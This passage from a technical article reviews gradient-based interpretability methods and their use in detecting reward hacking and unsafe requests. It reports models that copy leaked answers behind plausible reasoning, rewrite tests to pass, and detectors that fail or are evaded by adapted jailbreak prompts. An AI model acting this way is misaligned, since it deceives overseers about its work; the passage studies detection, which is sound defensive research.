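For each batch of inputs, the program keeps only the 10% of amounts with the largest absolute values and adjusts r and v to reduce the error. It also restricts each subnetwork to low-rank changes to the weight matrices. This saves memory, and Chrisman and colleagues expect a part that handles few features to need only a low rank.

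The table shows what L3D found in four small networks. In all of them, only a few inputs or groups of inputs were active at a time.

| What the network computes | Subnetworks allowed | Subnetworks found |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of 5 inputs, through 2 hidden units | 5 | One per input |
| Weighted sums of 10 inputs | 10 | One per input |
| Weighted sums of 30 inputs, active in groups of 5 | 8 | One per group, and 2 unused |
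| Squares of 5 inputs | 5 | One per input |

The copying network represents five inputs with two hidden units, so the inputs interfere with one another when several are active. L3D still recovered almost exactly the direction in which the network encodes each input, with an error of 19%. In the second network, the parts also share weights, but the coefficients that Chrisman and colleagues calculated from the subnetworks explained 92% of the variance in the true coefficients, and the error was 6.4%.

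In the network with grouped inputs, each part should have rank 5 because it combines five inputs, but subnetworks of rank 1 fitted the gradients nearly as well as those of rank 5. A good fit therefore doesn't show that a subnetwork contains the whole part.

In the copying and squaring networks, moving the weights along one subnetwork mainly changed the matching output. In the copying network, a large enough move switched off that output's computation. The squaring network, with four hidden layers, was a harder test because its loss doesn't change in a simple way as the weights move. Larger moves in that network began to affect other outputs, but much less than the matching one. This is stronger evidence than selectivity alone because the subnetworks also matched known answers. But the tasks consist of separate computations on inputs that are rarely active together, as L3D assumes.

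Chrisman and colleagues then applied L3D to one attention block of TinyStories-8M, a small model that writes children's stories, and allowed 100 subnetworks. Many responded to recognisable phrases. One affected the prediction of "you" after "Thank", and another the prediction of "day" after "From that". The error was 40%, which may be partly due to the small number of subnetworks. In a block of MobileNetV3-small, an image classifier, the error was 23%, but 40% of the subnetworks went unused and many of the others were harder to interpret. Chrisman and colleagues didn't test the effect of changing either model's weights, so the causal evidence for L3D comes from the smaller networks they tested earlier.

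### Directions learned in fine-tuning

A large model has too many weights for most of these calculations, but fine-tuning often changes far fewer numbers. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes

output = (W + BA) × input

Training changes only A and B, which together form a low-rank adapter. If W is 1,000 by 1,000 and the rank is 8, then B is 1,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,000, so training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

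Rosser (2026) used such adapters in *Gradient Atoms* to look for the behaviours that a fine-tuning dataset teaches. He fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B on 5,000 instructions and responses covering tasks such as arithmetic, grammar correction and programming. The adapters had rank 8 and altered the query and value matrices in all 34 layers, so training adjusted 2.2 million numbers instead of the model's 4 billion parameters.

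Rosser computed the gradient of the loss on each instruction–response pair with respect to these numbers. For each of the 136 adapter matrices, he kept the gradient's components along 50 leading directions of an approximate Fisher matrix and divided each component by the square root of its Fisher value. Without this division, the directions to which the loss is most sensitive would dominate. This gave a vector of 6,800 numbers for each pair, which he scaled to length 1.

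A standard program for sparse dictionary learning then looked for 500 directions, called atoms, such that

compressed gradient ≈ α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + α₅₀₀d₅₀₀

with most of the amounts α equal to zero. The program balances the accuracy of the fit against a penalty for using many atoms. Finally, Rosser measured each atom's coherence, the average cosine between the original, uncompressed gradients of the 20 examples that used the atom most.

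Only five of the 500 atoms had a coherence above 0.5. Rosser labelled them short factual answers, grammar editing, yes-or-no answers, simple arithmetic, and sorting into categories. A total of 43 exceeded 0.1, and he described most of the remaining 457 as noise or overly broad mixtures.

To test whether atoms could steer the model, Rosser converted five of them back into changes to the adapters. He added or subtracted each change at five strengths and asked the model 100 questions, about 60 of which invited the behaviour. A program checked the answers for simple patterns such as lines starting with a bullet. The table gives the percentage of answers showing the behaviour, with the highest and lowest values over the ten settings. "Asking for missing input" is what Rosser calls "refusal".

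| Behaviour | Coherence | Unchanged model | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers | 0.647 | 39 | 51 | 0 |
| Writing code | 0.201 | 42 | 58 | 28 |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50 | 55 | 0 |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33 | 94 | 0 |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58 | 59 | 8 |

Each of the five atoms could reduce its associated behaviour, although code only fell to 28%. Increases were less common. The rises of 1 and 5 points could easily be due to chance, especially since each was the best result from ten settings. Numbered lists may also have had little room to rise, since the unchanged model already used them about as often as the questions invited them.

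The reductions are hard to interpret because Rosser didn't report what a random change of the same size would do. A large enough change to the weights could stop a model from producing bullets or code by damaging it, and he notes that the model's output became incoherent at high strengths of the yes-or-no atom. The rise in bulleted lists from 33% to 94% is better evidence, since general damage would be less likely to produce orderly lists. The atom that caused this rise had a coherence of only 0.103, so coherence didn't reliably predict which atoms could steer the model.

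### How components get their labels

A factorisation produces lists of numbers that people have to interpret, usually by reading the inputs with the largest amounts of a component and looking for a theme. People can see themes in almost any collection, so Matena and Raffel mixed groups of top inputs with groups of random ones and asked human evaluators whether each group had a theme. If "maybe" counts as yes, the evaluators found a theme in 78% of the topic components and 90% of the trivia components, but in only 3% and 1% of the random groups. Gemini 3, a language model, gave similar results.

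The theme shared by a component's top inputs doesn't reliably predict when the component will appear. One component from the film reviews seemed to respond to praise for a named actor or director. When Matena and Raffel had its top 128 reviews rewritten as negative, the component's average amount fell from 0.192 to 0.014. Removing people's names instead roughly halved it, to 0.094. Both drops fit that description, but some newly written reviews that praised named directors and actors contained none of the component.

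Rosser labelled the 50 most coherent atoms by reading their top 20 examples, but did not compare them with random groups. He observes that the atoms group examples by kind of task rather than by subject, and takes this as a sign of shared computations. Similar answers could also explain some of this grouping. The error signal depends directly on the target tokens, so examples whose answers begin with "Yes" or "No" should have partly similar gradients even if the model computes those answers in different ways.

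Selection also affects how interpretable the components appear. Chrisman and colleagues describe the ten language-model subnetworks in their main text as "cherry-picked" and list the full set in an appendix. Rosser steered the model with five of the 500 atoms, which he chose to cover a range of behaviours and coherence scores. His results show that some atoms can steer a model, but they don't give a success rate for atoms in general.

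### How many components are there?

In the small networks, Chrisman and colleagues knew how many parts to expect. When they limited L3D to three subnetworks for the network that squares five inputs, it found only three of the five computations. With 10 or 15 subnetworks, the fit improved and a few went unused, so unused subnetworks can be a sign that the limit is high enough.

Language models give no such clear signal of the right number of components. For the film reviews, NPEFF's reconstruction error fell steadily as the number of components rose, from 0.53 with 32 components to 0.39 with 512 and 0.32 with 2,048. An error of 1 would mean the components explained nothing. The error also fell on reviews that hadn't been used to find the components, from 0.54 to 0.36, so the additional components weren't only fitting accidents of the data. But Matena and Raffel found that broad components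 tended to split into narrower ones, and they conclude that the right number depends mainly on how fine a description someone wants.

More components also made the result less stable. Matena and Raffel repeated the factorisation with different random starting values and matched each component with its closest counterpart. For 32 review components, the average similarity was 0.93 for the directions and 0.83 for the amounts (how much each input used each component). For 512 components, these fell to 0.85 and 0.61. The directions were therefore fairly reproducible, but the amounts depended more on the starting values.

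Gradient Atoms shows similar splitting. Three of Rosser's 50 labelled atoms concern grammar correction and five concern code generation. The atoms within each group might reflect different mechanisms or arbitrary divisions of the same one. The sparsity penalty also affects how many examples each atom is active for. With a penalty of 0.01, a typical atom was active for about 2,500 of the 5,000 examples. With 0.1, the value Rosser used, it was active for about 100, and with 1.0 no atom was active for any example.

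### Parts that add up to the weights

A gradient direction describes a possible change to the network's weights, but it doesn't show how much of the existing weights belongs to each mechanism. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to divide the weights themselves. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) makes the same distinction between methods that reconstruct weights and L3D, which reconstructs gradients.

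Suppose the three-weight network from the earlier example has the weights (5, 2, 2). A parameter decomposition could divide them into (5, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 2). The rotated directions give another two parts, (3.5, 3.5, 3.5) and (1.5, −1.5, −1.5), that sum to the same weights, so the sum alone can't identify the parts. We can distinguish the two divisions by removing parts. For an input that uses only the first weight, removing (0, 2, 2) leaves the output unchanged, but removing either of the rotated parts changes it.

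Braun and colleagues combine these requirements in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, looks for parts that add up to the weights, and uses gradients to estimate how much each part matters for an input. It then trains the parts so that the few most important ones reproduce the network's output, and penalizes parts that have a high rank or span many layers. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey call this method impractical because it takes a lot of computation and is sensitive to its settings. Their replacement uses rank-1 parts, trains a separate function to predict which parts matter for each input, and removes random combinations of the others to check that the output stays the same.

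*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) made the check stricter. Its method, VPD, also searches for the combination of supposedly unneeded parts whose full or partial removal does the most damage, and trains the decomposition to withstand it. One penalty limits how many parts each input needs, and another limits how many inputs need each part. A remainder term covers any difference between the sum of the parts and the original weights, and training keeps it small.

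These checks, which have no equivalent in a factorisation of gradients, discourage the splitting seen in NPEFF. Suppose a program made two copies of the part (0, 2, 2) and treated only one as necessary for each input. The output would then have to be the same with or without the other copy. But with both present, the last two weights would be 4 instead of 2, which would generally change the output.

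Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 rank-1 parts, of which 9,972 were ever measurably used, and an average of 205 were needed at each token. In a separate test, they allowed from half to four times as many parts as in the main decomposition, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. This is a better answer to how many parts there are than NPEFF or Gradient Atoms can give, at least for this model and these training settings.

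The parts could also span several of a network's usual units. Bushnaq and colleagues switched off parts of one attention layer's query matrix one at a time and measured how much the model attended to recent tokens. Only one part caused a large drop when removed, and its weights were spread across several attention heads.

The decomposition is still only an approximation. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the parts marked as needed, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, about the level the original model had reached after 12% of its training. In the strict check, which searches for the most damaging combination of removals, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches wouldn't necessarily be desirable, but the second figure means that removing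 some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts greatly changes the model's predictions.

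## Can gradients show how a language model reached its answer?

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, but the text may not reflect how they reached the answer. Suppose a math problem comes with an ID number that happens to be the solution. A reader may be unable to tell whether a model worked the problem out or copied the ID and wrote a plausible derivation that ends in the right number.

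In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained models on problems that leaked the answer in this way. In one problem, the model must count the ways to arrange seven books on a shelf under certain conditions, and the answer is 48. Its solution looks orderly and ends with 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 = 48, although that product is 96. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a loophole instead of doing the task. Reward hacking is called implicit when the written reasoning hides the loophole.

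In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) try to detect implicit hacks from the weight gradient of the written response. They expect copying and solving to involve different computations and therefore produce different gradients. But gradients can also differ because the texts use different words or answer harder questions, so separating two groups of responses by their gradients doesn't prove that the model computed them differently.

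### From a written response to 1,024 numbers

The method, Gradient Fingerprint, uses the model's own response as the target. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the response, the loss is

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …]

This sum has no terms for the prompt's tokens, but those tokens affect the probability of every token in the response. A small training step against the gradient would make the model more likely to write the same response.

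To save computation, the method uses only five layers. It measures the cosine between each token's vector before and after every layer, averages over the responses, and keeps the five layers with the lowest averages because they change the vectors' direction most. It then adds LoRA adapters of rank 32 to the attention matrices in these layers and computes gradients only for the adapters.

Of an adapter's two matrices, B normally starts at zero and A at random values, so a new adapter doesn't change the model's output. With these starting values, the gradient for A is zero, and the gradient for B is a sum over tokens:

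gradient for B = sum of (error signal) × (A × layer input)ᵀ

The result still combines error signals with activations, as any weight gradient does, but A has mixed and compressed the activations.

The adapter gradients are still too long to compare conveniently, so the method shortens them by random projection. It multiplies each gradient g by the same matrix M, which has 1,024 rows of random numbers:

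shortened gradient = M g / √1,024

This projection approximately preserves the distances between gradients. Suppose a gradient is (3, 4), whose squared length is 25, and every entry of M is +1 or −1 at random. Multiplying the gradient by a row of M gives 3 + 4 = 7, 3 − 4 = −1, or one of these with the opposite sign. The squares, 49 and 1, are equally likely and average 25, so the square from a single row is a poor estimate of the squared length but is right on average. Averaging the squares from 1,024 rows reduces the typical error to about 4% or less, however many entries the gradient has. The same argument applies to the distance between two gradients, because projecting their difference gives the difference between their projections. The shortened gradient no longer shows which weights its numbers came from, so it can't be used to locate anything in the network.

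Finally, the method scales every shortened gradient to length 1, so the fingerprint contains only the gradient's direction. The squared distance between two fingerprints is then 2 minus twice their cosine.

### Two clusters and 32 labels

K-means, a standard algorithm, sorts the fingerprints into two clusters without using labels. It repeatedly assigns each fingerprint to the nearer of two centres, then moves each centre to the average of the fingerprints assigned to it.

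To find out which cluster contains the hacks, a strong language model, GPT-5.3, reads the 16 responses closest to each centre and judges whether each one looks like a hack. It isn't told what the loophole is. The cluster with the larger share of apparently honest responses is labelled "non-hacking". These 32 judgments are used only to name the clusters and don't affect the boundary between them.

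If d_hack and d_honest are a fingerprint's squared distances from the two centres, its score is

score = exp(−d_hack) / [exp(−d_hack) + exp(−d_honest)]

For example, distances of 0.4 and 1.2 give a score of 0.69. A high score indicates a hack under this formula, but the paper's introduction describes the reverse.

### How the true labels were made

Wang, Pham and colleagues took two of their three tasks from Wang, Joshi and colleagues. In the mathematics task, the prompt includes the correct answer disguised as a problem ID. In the programming task, it includes a solution and an instruction not to cheat. The true labels come from a counterfactual test, which replaces the correct hint with a wrong one. The original response counts as honest if the model still solves the problem and as a hack if it fails.

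The third task uses multiple-choice logic questions from AR-LSAT, a collection based on a law school admission test. The prompts don't leak the answer, but a model can earn the reward by guessing the right option, even if its reasoning is bad. GPT-5 read each response, and those with unsound reasoning counted as hacks.

### Results on the three tasks

Wang, Pham and colleagues compared Gradient Fingerprint with two other detectors at several points during training. One, TRACE, by Wang, Joshi and colleagues, cuts off the model's reasoning at various points, makes the model answer immediately, and measures how early the model can earn the reward. A model that has copied the answer should need little of its reasoning. The other is a monitor, a language model that reads the response and looks for signs of a hack.

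The table gives approximate F1 scores in percent. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases that the detector flags.

| Task | Gradient Fingerprint | TRACE | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Programming | 80 | 60 | 10 |
| Mathematics, early in training | 77 | at most 53 | at most 43 |

The comparison is not quite even, because TRACE and the monitor used no labelled examples. The monitor was also a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters, or 32 billion for programming, while GPT-5.3 named the clusters. Wang, Pham and colleagues say the monitor represents text-based methods in general and isn't the best one possible. They didn't use GPT-5 as the monitor because having it read every response would have cost much more.

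The scores are also hard to interpret on their own because the paper doesn't say whether F1 refers to hacks, honest responses or an average of the two. If the clusters decide the labels, the programming score can't refer to honest responses alone. By the counterfactual test, only 55% to 59% of the responses in the "non-hacking" cluster were honest, so F1 for honest responses couldn't exceed 0.74 even if that cluster contained every honest response. If F1 refers to hacks, a useless detector that called every response a hack would have scored about 0.90 late in training, when 81% of the responses were hacks. It would score much lower on an average of the two classes.

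GPT-5.3 rated at least 94% of the responses it checked from that cluster as honest. So the method can label the clusters correctly even when many of the hacks look convincing, but a user who trusted the judge's figure would greatly underestimate how many hacks the "non-hacking" cluster contained.

### When nearly every response is a hack

On the mathematics questions, F1 fell sharply as more responses exploited the loophole. It was 0.77 after 5 training steps, 0.67 after 15 and 0.16 after 20, when 92% of the responses were hacks. Wang, Pham and colleagues explain that their clustering method favours groups of similar size, so it splits the hacks into separate groups when there are very few honest responses. On the logic questions, the fingerprints formed three groups instead of two after 25 steps, and F1 fell from 0.83 to 0.77.

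They argue that late detection matters less, since early detection leaves time to intervene. But someone using the method wouldn't know the share of hacks in advance and so couldn't tell when the clusters had stopped being meaningful. The results also depend on the number of clusters. For mathematics after 10 steps, using four clusters instead of two lowered F1 from 0.75 to 0.63.

### Choosing better training examples

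Wang, Pham and colleagues also used the fingerprints to repair models that had begun to exploit a loophole. They stopped training before hacks dominated, had the model answer the training problems, and kept only responses with correct answers. They then used a detector to select the responses that seemed honest, and fine-tuned the model on those. The table gives the resulting accuracy in percent. For mathematics and programming, an answer counts as correct only if it passes the counterfactual test.

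| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 30.5 | 19.6 | 45.6 |
| Random selection | 32.0 | 15.9 | 48.3 |
| Selection by TRACE | 35.0 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Selection by Gradient Fingerprint | 37.1 | 23.3 | 53.5 |
| No intervention | 5.7 | 16.2 | 44.3 |
| No loophole at any point | 48.4 | 36.5 | – |

Gradient Fingerprint did better than the other two selection methods on every task. Its lead over TRACE was about 9 of 440 problems in mathematics, 21 of 271 in programming and 7 of 230 in logic, so only the programming result is clearly more than chance. In mathematics, 88% of the responses it selected passed the counterfactual test, compared with 71% for TRACE.

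This is useful whatever the fingerprints measure. A filter that selected more responses to problems the model could solve without help would also select more that pass the test, and fine-tuning on them might bring the same improvement.

### Text, difficulty or computation?

The logic results can't show that gradients reveal anything the text doesn't, because GPT-5 assigned the true labels by reading the same reasoning that produced the gradient and judging whether it was sound. A high score means the gradient's direction is related to flaws a careful reader can see.

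The counterfactual test is better in this respect, but it confounds copying with difficulty. If a model solved every easy problem itself and copied the answer to every hard one, all of its hacks would be responses to hard problems, which probably differ from easy ones in topic, vocabulary and the kind of argument they require. These differences affect the gradient, because its error signals depend on the words of the response and its activations depend on the whole text. Two clusters of gradients could therefore match the labels well by separating hard problems from easy ones, even if they contained no trace of the copying.

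The test also labels a response without examining it, by running the model again with a different prompt. If the model fails this second run, that shows it follows wrong hints on this problem, but it may still have worked out the answer properly when the hint was right.

Text length is a less likely explanation. In the mathematics task, the hacks averaged 299 words and the honest responses 288 after 5 steps, and 282 and 292 after 10 steps. The original gradients also had similar lengths, and the scaling removes any difference. Wang, Pham and colleagues conclude that the method uses more than simple features of the text. But they didn't compare hacks with honest responses of equal difficulty, and responses with similar word counts can still contain different words.

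A related benchmark shows how much such a confound can matter. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) studied reasoning that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to how the model reached its answer. Whether the answer was wrong predicted the label better (AUROC 0.696) than the best measure built for the purpose (0.651). Among wrong answers, where 69% of the unfaithful reasoning occurred, none of those measures was detectably better than chance. A language model acting as judge did better, with 0.782 overall and 0.679 on wrong answers. Correctness can't be the confound in the hint experiments, because every response there has a correct answer, but whether the model could have found the answer without the hint might be.

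Angdembay and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who used a model's activations to detect when a hint had influenced its reasoning. Activations recorded before the model wrote any reasoning worked as well as a monitor that read the reasoning, and activations recorded afterwards worked better. Perhaps the hint had already determined the model's answer before it began to write, or the early activations indicated that the problem was too hard for it. Either way, a detector might be able to predict the label without using the written solution.

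The direct way to control for difficulty is to compare honest and dishonest responses to the same problem. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for a programming model, Qwen3-8B, that could take shortcuts such as rewriting the tests its code had to pass. They calculated a separate AUROC for each of 239 problems that had both kinds of response and averaged the results, so differences in difficulty between problems couldn't help the detector. Their best detector, which combined activations with features of the finished code, reached 0.997. But most of the shortcuts were visible in the files. Where the model could edit the tests, 98.2% of the shortcuts changed them. The experiment is a good example of how to control for difficulty, but it doesn't show how well a detector would find shortcuts that leave no visible sign.

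### Are gradients better than activations here?

Wang, Pham and colleagues also clustered the same mathematics responses by text embeddings (vectors that summarise a text's content) and by activations from the same five layers. They then trained a linear classifier on the activations, using labelled examples. The table gives the F1 scores at four points in training.

| Method | 5 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps | 20 steps |
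|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Fingerprint | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| Activations, clustered | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Text embeddings, clustered | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Activations, classifier | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

Until hacks became dominant, gradients outperformed activations, which outperformed text embeddings. This ranking is the best evidence that the fingerprints contain more than the text's general content. The additional information may not concern copying, though, because difficulty could affect gradients more than it affects embeddings.

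The linear classifier's score of 0.49 is puzzling because, given labels and the same activations, it should be able to match the clusters' 0.65. K-means with two centres divides the space with a flat boundary, and a linear classifier can learn any flat boundary. It is more likely that this classifier had too few examples, or that something went wrong in its training, than that a linear classifier can't detect these hacks, which is what Wang, Pham and colleagues conclude. The table therefore probably understates how well these hacks can be detected from activations.

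Other researchers have detected reward hacking from activations, though on different data and without comparing activations with gradients. Jiang and colleagues mostly used linear classifiers on activations. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) used activations from a model with two alternative adapters, one trained on examples of reward hacking and one as a control. Jiang and colleagues point out that the labels in that paper record which version of the model wrote a response, so a classifier could succeed by recognising the adapter rather than the reward hacking.

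### The same text in two models

Another way to rule out the text as an explanation is to keep it fixed and change the model. Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024) built an earlier detector, *GradSafe*, that allows this comparison, although it looks for unsafe requests instead of copied answers. They expected unsafe requests to have similar gradients if the target was a response that agreed to help, so they appended "Sure" to each prompt and computed the gradient of the loss on that word in Llama-2 7B, a chat model with safety training.

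The method starts with just two unsafe prompts and two safe ones. It splits each weight matrix's gradient into rows and columns, and averages the unsafe prompts' gradients for each piece. It keeps only the pieces where the unsafe prompts' cosine similarity with that average exceeds the safe prompts' by more than 1. The safe gradients in these pieces must point partly away from the unsafe ones, because a cosine can't be greater than 1. A new prompt's score is its average cosine similarity with the unsafe gradients over the pieces kept.

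The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve. A score of 1 is perfect, and random guessing scores about the fraction of prompts that are unsafe. ToxicChat contains prompts from real users, and XSTest contains 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts written to identify models that are too cautious. Llama Guard is a version of Llama-2 fine-tuned on about 10,000 examples to recognise unsafe material.

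| Detector | ToxicChat | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 0.755 | 0.936 |
| Llama Guard | 0.635 | 0.889 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.604 | 0.779 |

GPT-4 gave only yes-or-no answers, so Xie and colleagues compared it with GradSafe by F1 score. GPT-4 scored slightly higher on XSTest (0.921 to 0.900) but lower on ToxicChat (0.604 to 0.707).

When Xie and colleagues used the version of Llama-2 without safety training, GradSafe's score on XSTest fell from 0.936 to 0.574, not far above the 0.44 expected from guessing. The prompts and the target were the same, so wording alone can't explain how well the method worked on the chat model. The gradients must reflect something the model learned in its later training, most likely to refuse such requests. The score also depended on the target. Replacing "Sure" with "I'm Sorry" gave 0.914, while replacing it with the uninformative "I" gave 0.687.

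This control is stronger than any in the Gradient Fingerprint experiments, but it doesn't identify a mechanism. The chat model's activations, or the probability it gives to "Sure", might separate the prompts just as well, and Xie and colleagues didn't test either. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) also reports that GradSafe became ineffective against prompts adapted to evade it.
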